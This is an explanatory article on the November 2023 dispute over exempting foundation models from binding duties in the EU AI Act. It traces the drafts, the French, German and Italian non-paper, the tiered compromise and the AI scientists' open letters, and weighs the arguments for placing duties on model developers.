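# AI scientists' November 2023 appeals against exempting foundation models from the EU AI Act

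## The AI Act and the November 2023 deadlock over foundation models

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on it in December 2023 and adopted it in 2024. In the last weeks before that agreement, negotiations stalled over whether companies that train foundation models should have legal duties of their own. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data at scale that can be adapted to many tasks. The usual example was GPT-4, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked that developers of such models be exempt from the Act's binding rules and follow codes of conduct instead. A number of AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Gary Marcus and Stuart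 Russell, objected in open letters.

To judge those letters, readers need to know something about the three governments' proposal, which is hard to understand without the two and a half years of drafts that came before it.

### Duties that follow the use

According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, its 2021 proposal was meant to burden companies only where an AI system was likely to pose a high risk to fundamental rights or safety. The risk level depended on how a system was used, so two programs built with the same technique could be treated very differently. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices. For high-risk uses, including law enforcement, it proposed requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and a company would have to show that its system met them before putting it on the market. Chatbots carried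 only minimum transparency duties and spam filters none, according to *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary in the European law journal eucrim.

The Act sorted AI systems by use. This works if somebody knows what a system is for before it is sold, but nobody knows that about a foundation model. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) quoted Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, as saying that large language models have no inherent use and that even the people who make them do not know everything they can do.

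Suppose a developer sells access to its model, and a downstream company builds it into a tool for the police. Under the logic of the 2021 proposal, the high-risk duties fall on the downstream company, which did not choose the training data and probably cannot inspect it. Google, and industry groups to which Microsoft belonged, thought this was roughly right. Perrigo reported their argument that a developer cannot foresee every application, so whoever chooses a risky one should be responsible. Their opponents answered that only the developer knows how the model was made and is able to change it.

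### From a narrow rule to a broad one

The member states' governments negotiate in the Council and take six-month turns holding its presidency, which drafts the Council's texts. In 2021 the Slovenian presidency wrote an Article 52a that kept strictly to regulating AI by its use. Putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring the system under the Act, and whoever gave it a regulated purpose would count as its provider.

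The French presidency deleted that article on 13 May 2022. Its replacement, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that *may* be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The provider would have to manage risks, govern its data, draw up technical documentation and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. It would also check its own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and give downstream companies the information they needed to comply. A provider would be exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, so long as it did this in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized firms would also be exempt.

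The French presidency thus replaced the Slovenian carve-out with binding duties on general-purpose AI. This contrasts strikingly with France's position in November 2023, although a presidency brokers for all the member states, so its text is weak evidence of what the French government itself wanted. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Czech presidency that followed went further and proposed that high-risk general-purpose AI meet all the obligations of high-risk systems.

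OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the question stopped being a technicality. On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted its position, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions according to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It brought the term "foundation model" into the legal text for the first time and attached duties to the model itself, whatever anyone later did with it. Under the new Article 28b in the European Parliament's amendments, a developer had to do the following before release:

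- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for instance with the help of independent experts, and document whatever risks remained;
- train only on datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how far people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and have independent experts take part in the evaluation;
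- make use of applicable standards on energy and waste, once such standards existed, and build the model so that its consumption could be measured;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let downstream companies meet their own obligations;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to meet the Act's transparency rules for systems that interact with people, build in safeguards against unlawful content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

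Article 28b had no size threshold, so a start-up had the same obligations as Google, and releasing a model under an open-source licence did not reduce them. This breadth worried governments in the Council, and the compromises attempted that autumn were mostly meant to narrow it.

### The tiered approach and its collapse

The compromise took shape in the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the text of a law. At the session of 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission orally suggested a two-tier approach, without a written text. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays the press account that best practices such as documentation and testing would apply to foundation models generally, and further obligations such as evaluation or outside audits to some of them.

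Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a paper on 17 October, ahead of the next trilogue. The fullest account of its three-tier scheme is *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by the European AI Forum, an association of European AI companies that opposed the scheme. The first tier covered all foundation models. Their developers would document the model and its training, report the results of internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and evaluate it on benchmarks. The second tier covered "very capable" models, which the presidency planned to identify by computing power, and added red-teaming by vetted outsiders. The third covered general-purpose systems with very many registered business or retail users.

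The Forum objected mainly to using training computation as the measure. It argued that the amount of computation used to train a model has no bearing on the risk the model poses, that any fixed threshold would need constant updating, and that developers could easily get around it. This is a fair criticism of computation as a proxy for risk, but it applies much less to tiers themselves, which the Forum wrote that it did not oppose. It proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for every foundation model. Developers who kept their models closed would also need outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. Aleph Alpha, the German developer that the German government would soon be defending against this kind of regulation, was a co-signatory.

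Taylor Wessing considered an agreement on tiers likely after the trilogue of 24 October. On 7 November the EU policy news outlet Euractiv reported that the Spanish presidency had circulated a first draft of the obligations, in which the most powerful models were now called "high-impact". The same day the presidency proposed how to enforce the obligations. According to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the proposal would give the Commission exclusive powers to investigate compliance with some of the obligations and to demand access to a model.

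The talks broke down three days later, on 10 November, when the Parliament's side walked out of a technical meeting with the member states' representatives over foundation models. Euractiv reported that day that the whole law was at risk because France, with support from Germany and Italy, now opposed any regulation of foundation models. In TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament, described the Council's position on 14 November as next to nothing for smaller models and "transparency, perhaps, for the bigger ones".

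### The non-paper, clause by clause

On Saturday 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated an informal position document, or non-paper, of about two pages titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It starts from the premise that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in the application. The three governments therefore distinguished models from general-purpose AI *systems*, the products that people use, and wanted the law to deal with the systems.

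They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The codes could follow the principles from the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes. They opposed binding rules on the grounds that such norms were "un-tested", but called for self-regulation "in the meantime", which leaves room for legislation later. They also rejected the two-tier approach, without giving a reason.

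Developers would have to write a model card for each foundation model and make it available, the only mandatory element of the governments' proposal. The card would contain the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments gave examples from existing industry practice, including the number of parameters, the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. They set no minimum for any of these. A developer might have to report on its red-teaming, but the text did not require it to red-team well or to withhold a model that did badly.

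The governments wrote that an AI governance body "could" help develop guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer's breach of the code to this body, which should make suspected violations public. The governments did not mention access to the models themselves, though eleven days earlier the Spanish presidency had wanted the Commission to have it.

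There would be no sanctions at first. A sanction system could follow after an observation period, whose length the governments left open, if breaches of the transparency requirements were repeatedly observed and reported and the developers did not correct them. Even then, a proper analysis and an impact assessment would have to come first. With no sanction system in place before that, a developer that broke the code in the first years would seem to have had little to fear beyond publicity.

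The first news reports differed on how much of this was mandatory. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quoted the phrase "mandatory self-regulation", but the version of the agency's report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) described voluntary commitments that would bind the providers that signed up. According to TIME, developers would have to publish the information. In the governments' text, the model cards read as compulsory, but it is less clear whether the rest of the code was. Euronews also reported that the Parliament had wanted a code of conduct to bind only the major, mostly American providers at first. That does not match Article 28b, which applied to every developer and was not a code of conduct.

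### In what sense an exemption

Critics soon spoke of exempting foundation models, which was partly accurate. The non-paper would have exempted the models compared with the Parliament's draft or the Spanish tiers. Under it, the Act would have given developers no duty to assess or reduce their models' risks, and no regulator could have fined them for neglecting those risks.

The proposed exemption applied to foundation models, not to the applications built on them. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the Act would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath. OpenAI would have had obligations as the seller of an app, and so would any downstream company that put GPT-4 to a high-risk use. The extent of OpenAI's obligations is hard to estimate, because the 2021 proposal contained few requirements for chatbots and the three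 governments did not specify what general-purpose systems should have to do. Other EU law, such as the data protection regulation, would have continued to apply. The non-paper also did not remove any existing protection, since the Commission's original proposal had no rules for foundation models as such and the Parliament's version was still only a negotiating position in November 2023.

"Exemption from binding duties on the model" is probably the fairest short description.

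### Why the three governments moved, and why time was short

France hoped that Mistral AI would become a European rival to the American developers, and Germany hoped the same of Aleph Alpha. Both companies trained foundation models, and executives of both had spoken out against regulating such models. TIME documented the companies' close ties to their governments. Cédric O, formerly President Macron's secretary of state for the digital economy, part-owned and advised Mistral, and in October he warned that the Act could "kill" the company. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, cited Mistral as a promising firm at the AI safety summit in Britain in early November and said that Europe must innovate before it regulates. Robert Habeck, the German economics minister, appeared at the press conference where Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised $500 million. He said there that if Europe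 had the best regulation but no European companies, "we haven't won much".

Habeck worried more specifically that very large companies could comply with an over-strict law while a firm like Aleph Alpha might struggle. This concern about fixed costs is a reasonable objection to Article 28b, which had a single list of duties for everyone, but a much weaker one to tiers, which would have kept the heavier duties for the most capable models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had a broader objection that does apply to tiers. He told TIME that rules on applications were the only enforceable kind and the only way for Europe to prevent "US regulatory capture". Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, said in October that foundational technology needed no regulation, which seems inconsistent with the duties his company endorsed in the European AI Forum's statement the same month.

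France and Germany were also supporting AI with public money. Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and in August the German government promised to almost double its AI research funding, to nearly €1 billion over two years. Economics ministers from all three countries met in Rome in late October and committed to cutting administrative burdens on companies, in words that reappear in the non-paper. The academic blog Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed the governments' move to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral. TIME's report describes close ties and shared opinions, which suggest that the companies had influence but do not show that they caused the shift. Italy had no comparable company in the story, and the published record contains little to explain its position beyond the shared language about competitiveness.

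The disagreement threatened the AI Act because little time remained to resolve it. The final trilogue was due on 6 December, less than three weeks after the non-paper. Spain would hand over the Council presidency in January, and the negotiators wanted a finished text before February 2024 because the European elections in June might otherwise delay the law until early 2025. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* listed the remaining steps: a working group of member states on 21 November, a technical meeting with the Parliament on 24 November, and then the trilogue.

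On 19 November the Commission proposed a weaker version of the two tiers as a compromise. TIME described a non-binding code of conduct as the only extra burden on the most powerful models, while Meyer wrote that their makers would at least have to document them and submit to official monitoring. On either account, the proposal gave the Parliament far less than Article 28b. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models mapped the positions on 1 December (Stanford CRFM, 2023). The Parliament still held that requirements were necessary, and the Council was still split between the Spanish presidency's two tiers and the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy wanted. The scientists published their letters during these weeks, while the text was still being negotiated.

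## The appeals and their texts, dates, signatories and addressees

The scientists made their appeals in under three weeks. Gary Marcus issued the first warning around 10 November, when the talks broke down, and the last open letter came out on 28 November, eight days before the final trilogue. Two of the appeals were open letters with several signatories. Marcus also wrote two short texts alone, Yoshua Bengio and thirteen others published an op-ed in the French newspaper *Le Monde*, and Bengio commented in the press. They all wanted the AI Act to survive with binding rules, but they did not all ask for the same rules.

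### Marcus's two texts

Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who has founded two AI companies and testified about AI before a US Senate subcommittee. In his first warning, a newsletter post of a few lines titled *Crisis point in AI?*, he called the draft Act the closest thing to AI regulation "with real teeth" and wrote that it was in serious jeopardy. As the source of this news, he linked to a message on X by Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the negotiations for Euractiv. The ID number of a message on X encodes when it was posted, which in this case was the afternoon of 10 November, the day the Parliament's side walked out. Marcus therefore wrote on that day or shortly afterwards, about a week before the three governments circulated their non-paper.

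Marcus blamed the trouble on what was "potentially" regulatory capture, meaning that governments were doing the bidding of the companies they were supposed to govern. He gave no evidence beyond the link. He also imagined people looking back on the harms of generative AI and wondering whether they would have happened if Emmanuel Macron and Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, had not blocked the law, but he did not mention Italy. One reader replied that the regulations were overreaching and that Marcus needed to update his definition of regulatory capture. Opponents of regulating the models, such as Arthur Mensch of Mistral, also used the term.

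Marcus made no request in that post, but in his next text, a three-sentence letter dated 20 November and addressed to "European leaders", he asked them not to "gut the EU AI Act". He signed it alone. The letter was prompted by the crisis at OpenAI, whose board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. *The EU AI Act's Endgame*, an article in the business technology publication The Innovator, described a week of chaos in which five of the six directors, including Altman, lost their seats or quit. Marcus (2023) expected considerable instability to follow, and wrote that nobody could rely purely on companies to regulate themselves when even their internal governance could be so conflicted.

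Marcus's request was very general. He did not mention the two-day-old non-paper, foundation models, any article of the draft or any particular government. His letter makes clear that he wanted a strong Act, but not whether he wanted the Parliament's version, the Spanish tiers or something else. His argument from the events at OpenAI concerns companies' ability to govern themselves in general, so it would apply to makers of applications about as well as to developers of models.

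### The broader letter

The first of the two joint letters is harder to date. The fullest published record of both is Marcus's post *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, written on the day the second came out. He reported that he and others had signed two open letters "over the last few days", one to the German government, released that day, and one "more broadly to the world a few days ago". He reproduced long passages from each.

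The broader letter's signatories wrote that model cards and voluntary codes of conduct would not suffice. Those were the two instruments in the non-paper of 18 November, so the drafters had very probably read it or read about it. If so, they published the letter between about 18 and 27 November, more likely towards the end of that period because Marcus wrote of "a few days".

They asked the EU to put binding duties on the developers of "high-impact" models, the Spanish presidency's term for its upper tier. They expected this to affect fewer than 20 companies worldwide, each capitalised at more than 100 million dollars, compared with the thousands of European companies that might deploy the models. They thought the large developers should be responsible for managing risks that downstream companies, especially small ones, had no technical means of managing.

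This demand was narrower than the Parliament's Article 28b, which applied to every developer regardless of size. A related website, Tiered Approach, explained the proposed compromise in more detail and answered questions about it. Marcus also presented the letter as support for a compromise. He wrote that the sticking point was that some people considered the original rules too burdensome for smaller companies, and that the "obvious and correct compromise" was the Spanish one, which put the greatest burden on the largest companies. He feared that the alternative was no law at all, after what he called five years of negotiation (in fact about two and a half).

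The signatories probably used the figure of 100 million dollars to describe the companies they expected the rules to cover, not to propose a legal threshold. It would have been a poor threshold for their purpose, because Aleph Alpha had just raised several times that sum. A rule based on capital could easily have covered this German company, whose burden the compromise was partly meant to relieve. Whether Aleph Alpha would have counted as a high-impact developer depended on the criterion for the upper tier, and the signatories did not propose one in the passages that Marcus reproduced.

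### Bengio in *Le Monde* and in the press

On 27 November *Le Monde* published on its website the op-ed *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, in which Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and eleven other AI specialists argued that Europe would weaken its historic position if it gave up an ambitious legal framework for AI. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind foundation models. Raja Chatila is a French roboticist. Nicolas Miailhe founded The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, and was its president at the time.

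The same day, negotiators for the Council and the Parliament ended another technical meeting without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

This appeal discussed the legislation in more detail than the others. Its fourteen signatories traced the drafts since 2021 and wrote that the Council had "very rightly" added general-purpose systems in November 2022. They identified the position of France, Germany and Italy as the main issue in the trilogue. They wrote that the negotiations were reportedly moving towards replacing the binding clauses with a code of conduct, which the signatories, but not the governments, called "voluntary". For this claim they used the French conditional, as journalists do for unconfirmed reports.

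The signatories asked the negotiators to keep binding obligations for developers in the Act, and described those in the Parliament's text as common-sense rules that most advanced industries already followed. They wanted developers to prevent and manage risks, give downstream companies complete and intelligible documentation, and have independent experts test their models before release and regularly afterwards. They attributed all three requirements to the Parliament, but the testing requirement seems stricter than Article 28b, which set no schedule of outside tests after release.

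It is not entirely clear how many developers the signatories wanted the regulation to cover. Most of the op-ed defends the Parliament's version, which covered all of them, but when the signatories stated what had to happen, they wrote that the providers of the *most capable* tools must be subject to the regulation. They may have meant this as a fallback position, insisting on rules for the most powerful models even if the Parliament's full list did not survive. It could also just be loose drafting in a 1,100-word newspaper article.

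Bengio's own comments fit the first reading. Stanford CRFM's 1 December survey of positions quoted him as saying that an exemption for foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public" and even against the spirit of having an AI Act. That is an objection to a complete exemption. In an email that Marcus paraphrased on 28 November, Bengio conceded that the criterion in the compromise was imperfect and would need refining over time, but considered a compromise with some criterion far better than leaving foundation models out.

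By "criterion" Bengio presumably meant the test for deciding which models belonged in the upper tier. The Spanish presidency planned to use computing power, which the European AI Forum had attacked. Bengio agreed with the critics of the tiers that the criterion was a problem, but not that it was a reason to abandon the tiers. Marcus suggested that a scientific committee could adjust the criterion as technology changed and people discovered new risks. The Stanford researchers, who also supported two tiers, preferred to measure a model's demonstrated impact on society, for instance by the number of its users or of the applications built on it. They wanted to leave the threshold to a new EU AI Office with the power to change it quickly.

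### The German letter

The second joint letter came out on Tuesday 28 November. Bareis (2023) reports in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, a Verfassungsblog article, that AI experts published the letter and sent it to the German government. Marcus and the Dutch trade publication Computable also named the German government as the addressee.

The signatories wanted the Act to require developers to deal with severe risks in the foundation model itself, before anyone builds on it. They "strongly" advised against self-regulation and wrote that the safety of foundation models "must be ensured by law". They also warned, in a sentence Bareis quoted, that if the negotiators left foundation models out, people would regard a weakened or failed Act as a "historic failure".

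The passages that Marcus and Bareis published do not mention tiers, a threshold or any specific duty such as outside red-teaming. The German government could have met the demand in several ways, including the Spanish approach, but not with the non-paper it had just backed. Leaving out these details was arguably sensible in a letter to a government that had rejected the two-tier approach ten days earlier, because the signatories could ask Berlin to give up one position without also asking it to endorse a rival scheme. But it left unclear how strict the rules would have to be to satisfy the signatories.

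Computable described the senders as an international group of prominent scientists, including Hinton and Bengio. It also interviewed Wil van der Aalst, a professor at RWTH Aachen University and chief scientist of the software company Celonis. The way it presented him strongly suggests that he had signed, though it did not say so. Van der Aalst feared that the Act was going in the wrong direction. He compared foundation models to the base of a pizza and worried that a single model might dominate the market, as Google dominated search with a share of more than 90 per cent.

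For van der Aalst, at least, the appeal was part of a longer effort to get the German government to listen to researchers. Seven weeks before the letter, van der Aalst, Brock, Chakraborty and sixteen other holders of Humboldt professorships in AI offered to advise the government on its AI strategy and on how to structure its funding, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) recommendations for the German government* (2023). Germany uses these professorships to attract leading researchers from abroad.

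### Signatories, organisers and addressees compared

| Date (2023) | Text | Addressee | Organiser | Notable signatories | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 November | Marcus's first post | Readers of his newsletter | Marcus | Marcus | None stated; a warning that the Act was in jeopardy |
| 20 November | Marcus's own letter | "European leaders" | Marcus | Marcus | Do not gut the Act |
| Probably between 18 and 27 November | The broader letter | Policymakers at large | Not named | Bengio, Hinton, Marcus; probably Russell and Schaake | Binding duties for the few developers of high-impact models |
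| 27 November | Op-ed in *Le Monde* | The newspaper's readers | Not named | Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe (fourteen in all) | Keep binding obligations for developers, at least for the most capable models |
| 28 November | The German letter | The German government | Not named | Bengio, Hinton, Marcus; probably Russell, Schaake and van der Aalst | Legal duties at the level of the model; no self-regulation |
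| By 1 December | Bengio's press statement | The public | None | Bengio | No exemption for foundation models |

The "probably" in the table comes from one ambiguous sentence. Marcus wrote that "a bunch of us", including Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell, Marietje Schaake and himself, had signed two open letters. This most naturally means that all five signed both, but it would still be true if Russell, for example, had signed only one. The Innovator attributed both letters to Marcus, Bengio and Hinton, but this is weak confirmation because the article quotes the same passages as Marcus's post and seems to rely on it. Computable's report is better evidence that Hinton and Bengio signed the German letter, since it includes an interview that Marcus did not have.

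Neither these accounts nor the websites establish who organised either joint letter. One possible candidate is KIRA, a Berlin think tank concerned with AI risks, which campaigned on the same issue. KIRA's *AI Act* (2024), its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, records that it argued for binding transparency and evaluation duties on providers of general-purpose AI, and later urged the German government to approve the negotiated text in the Council. The entry does not mention an open letter, and many organisations wanted such rules, so KIRA's position is weak evidence that it drafted the letters or collected the signatures. Tiered Approach had a prepared list of questions and answers, which suggests an organised effort behind the broader letter, but Marcus did not write who was responsible for it.

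One joint letter was addressed to the German government, and Marcus and The Innovator agree that the other was for policymakers generally. Its signatories wrote about European industry, European citizens and the aims of the Act, so they evidently had the EU's negotiators in mind, even though Marcus described the audience as "the world". Neither joint letter was addressed specifically to the French or Italian government. The op-ed in *Le Monde* came closest to an appeal to the French government. Its signatories wrote in French, criticised France's position by name and argued from the interests of French industry. The AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), dated 26 November, was addressed to Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Scholz together, but it came from a Brussels institute and belongs with the civil-society appeals.

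Marcus did not explain why the second letter was addressed to Germany. France, which had led the opposition, would have been at least as obvious a choice. Perhaps the organisers thought the German government would be easier to persuade, or had better contacts there.

"Scientists' letters" is a fair but slightly loose description. Hinton and Bengio are among the founders of modern deep learning. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and works on how to keep AI systems under human control. Van der Aalst works in process and data science, analysing how organisations work from their computer records. Schaake is a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who moved to Stanford University to work on technology policy.

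Marcus is the surprising name on this list, because he had spent years arguing that large language models were unreliable and overhyped, and had often disagreed publicly with Hinton about what deep learning could do. Even in the post announcing the letters, he called generative AI big tech's "new plaything", pointed out that its total revenue was a tiny fraction of the economy, and listed "runaway AI, if it's really a thing" among the dangers that would be left uncovered if the Act failed. Hinton and Bengio thought runaway AI might well be a real danger and had been warning about it since the spring.

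The signatories did not need to agree about how capable the models were or would become. Someone who thinks foundation models are dangerous because they are unreliable can want their developers to have legal duties, and so can someone who thinks they may become too powerful to control. This makes the joint signatures more informative than the same number from people who shared one view, but mainly about the technology. The signatories also made claims about compliance costs, liability and the competitiveness of European firms, and a Turing Award is little qualification for judging those. Of the people Marcus named, only Schaake had experience of making EU law.

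## The case for putting duties on model developers

The joint letters contain a technical argument about who is able to reduce a model's risks and an economic one about who would bear the costs. The technical argument is easier to judge as a list of steps. Put together from the passages of both letters that Marcus reproduced, it runs roughly like this:

1. Only the developer has access to and knowledge of the model's training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weaknesses.
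2. A downstream company that adapts the model has no feasible way to correct its underlying flaws.
3. Thousands of products can depend on one model, so one flaw can make all of them fail.
4. If the developer does not reduce a severe risk in the model itself, nobody will.
5. Whoever has the capacity to deal with a risk should be responsible for it.
6. The law should therefore give developers some of the responsibility.

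The signatories of the broader letter wanted to put only "some responsibility" on developers and did not propose to relieve downstream companies of theirs. An opponent therefore has to show that developers should have no binding duties, or none beyond publishing a model card, which was roughly the three governments' position.

### Access, knowledge and control

The claim about access is true of closed models, which customers use by sending text to the developer's computers and getting text back. Customers do not receive a copy of the model, cannot look at the training data, and can change the model only in ways the developer allows.

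The claim about developers' knowledge is weaker. In *Le Monde*, Bengio and colleagues called foundation models notoriously unreliable and wrote that even their designers do not understand exactly how the models work. If so, developers do not know all of their models' weaknesses, and an outsider may find some first. But only the developer can trace a weakness back to the training data and retrain the model, which is enough to support the argument for putting duties on developers.

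A developer can also foresee some flaws without knowing what anyone will use the model for. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 article on the OECD's AI website, gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI knew that the model's training data favoured English, because over 60 per cent of websites are in English. It could therefore expect worse results in other languages, whether a customer used the model to screen job applications or to write advertisements. This partly answers Google's objection that a developer cannot foresee every application.

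The fourth step of the letters' argument is too strong. The signatories of the German letter wrote that only developers can *comprehensively* address a model's risks, and then that risks left in the model "won't be mitigated at all". The second claim does not follow from the first, because a downstream company may be able to reduce a risk in part. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI and an ally of the signatories, conceded this in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). It said that application developers can reduce the risk of factual mistakes, although their products would be much more reliable if the underlying model were more accurate. It was more pessimistic about biased training data, which it expected to lead to more discriminatory outputs whatever the application developers did.

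The stronger claim does hold in one kind of case, when people who want to misuse a closed model rent it directly from its developer. With no downstream company in between, the developer is the only company in a position to stop them.

### A medical-advice chatbot

The computer scientist and AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2023), in *Keep Open Source Free!*, argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. One of his examples of an application was a medical device that uses a foundation model to interact with patients.

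Suppose a firm of ten people rents a closed model and builds a chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms. It can test a good deal on its own:

- how often doctors judge the chatbot's answers to be correct, in each language the firm sells in;
- whether the chatbot sends people to hospital when it should;
- whether the advice changes when the same symptoms come from a woman instead of a man;
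- whether the firm's own instructions, filters and reference texts work;
- whether testers can trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate answers or revealing patients' data.

Ng mentioned that many teams worry about such tricks and leaks, and he advertised a short course on reducing them, so he evidently thought application developers could do something about them.

Other checks and repairs need the developer, unless it gives somebody else access:

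- looking through the medical texts in the training data for errors, outdated advice and gaps;
- finding out whether the firm's test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may only show that the model memorised the answers;
- testing the model with its safeguards switched off;
- retraining the model to remove a flaw;
- protecting the model against tampering while it is in training;
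- comparing the failures that all its customers have reported.

Suppose the model tends to miss heart attacks in women because most of the texts it was trained on described men's symptoms. If the firm thought to test for this, it could find the problem and instruct the chatbot to ask women about the relevant symptoms. That would reduce the risk, contrary to the German letter's strongest sentence. But the firm would not know whether the same gap in the texts also affected advice about strokes or drug doses, and the developer's next medical customer would have to discover the problem again. The developer might not have known that anyone was using its model for medicine, and so might have had no particular reason to look for this flaw.

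The developer of a model and the company that builds a product on it each know something the other needs, which is a good reason to split the duties between them, as the Parliament's version of the Act did. *A law for foundation models* illustrates the split with a hypothetical recruitment tool built on GPT-4. OpenAI would have to assess and document the model. The company selling the tool would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, using information that its other suppliers owed it under a written agreement. A city that used the tool to fill vacancies would assess the effects on fundamental rights, and applicants could ask for an explanation of decisions about them.

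### Programming languages, engines and hammers

Arthur Mensch rejected duties on models in principle. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog on 16 November, Mensch called a foundation model an engine "devoid of usage" and compared it with the programming language C, which governments allow even though they ban malware written in it. He thought a foundation model was just a more abstract way of programming a computer.

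Mensch was right that the maker of a general tool cannot vet everything people do with it. But a programmer who writes malware in C has to know how malware works, whereas a model can supply that knowledge and write some of the code. C programmers can also find their mistakes by reading their own programs, but the medical firm never wrote an instruction to overlook heart attacks and has no program text to search for one. The Future of Life Institute also pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models and treat them as products. Comparing models to engines supports Mensch's argument even less than comparing them to programming languages, since aviation authorities certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft.

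Others compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, which no designer can make harmless. The Future of Life Institute compared it to guns instead, arguing that restrictions on how companies develop and distribute a technology can reduce harm even when people are the ones who misuse it. The gun example shows that governments sometimes regulate tools, but it doesn't establish that foundation models are more like guns than hammers. That depends on how much damage the models make possible, which the signatories disagreed about.

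Mensch has also made a better argument. According to a summary of a podcast interview on the website TubeGraph, he said regulators should press application makers to ensure that their products work safely. This would put "second order pressure" on developers, because application makers would demand suitable models from them. It could well work when the customer is large, can tell a good model from a bad one, and has to answer for any harm. A bank choosing between several suppliers might meet these conditions. The ten-person medical firm probably would not, and Stanford CRFM noted that developers often have much more bargaining power than downstream companies when they write contracts with them. Someone who rents a model to misuse it would put no such pressure on its developer.

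Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had preferred rules on applications since well before the dispute. He told AFP in 2021 that he was generally in favour of "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). In May 2024, when the Act received its final approval, he said the big question was whether governments should regulate research and development in AI, according to KTVZ's *Big Tech execs say Europe’s new AI law could harm innovation*. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Article 28b. A developer would have had to comply before putting a model on the market or into service, so a laboratory that trained a model and never released it would have had no duties. The objection is partly right, though, because a developer that did release its model would have had to show how it had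 reduced risks throughout development.

LeCun and Ng were right that harm depends on use. The same model can write advertisements and advise patients, and only the second use is likely to cause deaths. This is a good reason to keep the strictest requirements on applications, where the Act had always put them. But it would justify having no requirements for models only if the company that chooses the use could also control whatever goes wrong in it, and the medical firm does not have that control.

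### One evaluation or a thousand

The claim that one flaw can affect thousands of products matters more for the cost of correcting the flaw than for who can correct it. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, argued in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that correcting an error once at the source is better than correcting it a thousand times in deployment. He called this a "least-cost avoider" argument. In law and economics, the least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply.

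The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated €101,162 for an outside evaluation of a large model. Suppose such a model has 1,000 business customers, a number invented for illustration. If the developer evaluates the model once and shares the results, the total cost is about €100,000, or €100 per customer. If every customer repeats the same evaluation, they pay about €100 million between them.

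The sum omits the tests that customers would have to run on their own products in either case. Few of them would repeat the whole evaluation, and an independent laboratory could sell one report to all of them without any law requiring it. On the other hand, customers of a closed model could not repeat the developer's evaluation in full, however much they spent. The sum also leaves out quality. A thousand separate evaluations would probably find flaws that a single one missed, and if the developer's evaluation is poor, everyone who relies on it will repeat its errors.

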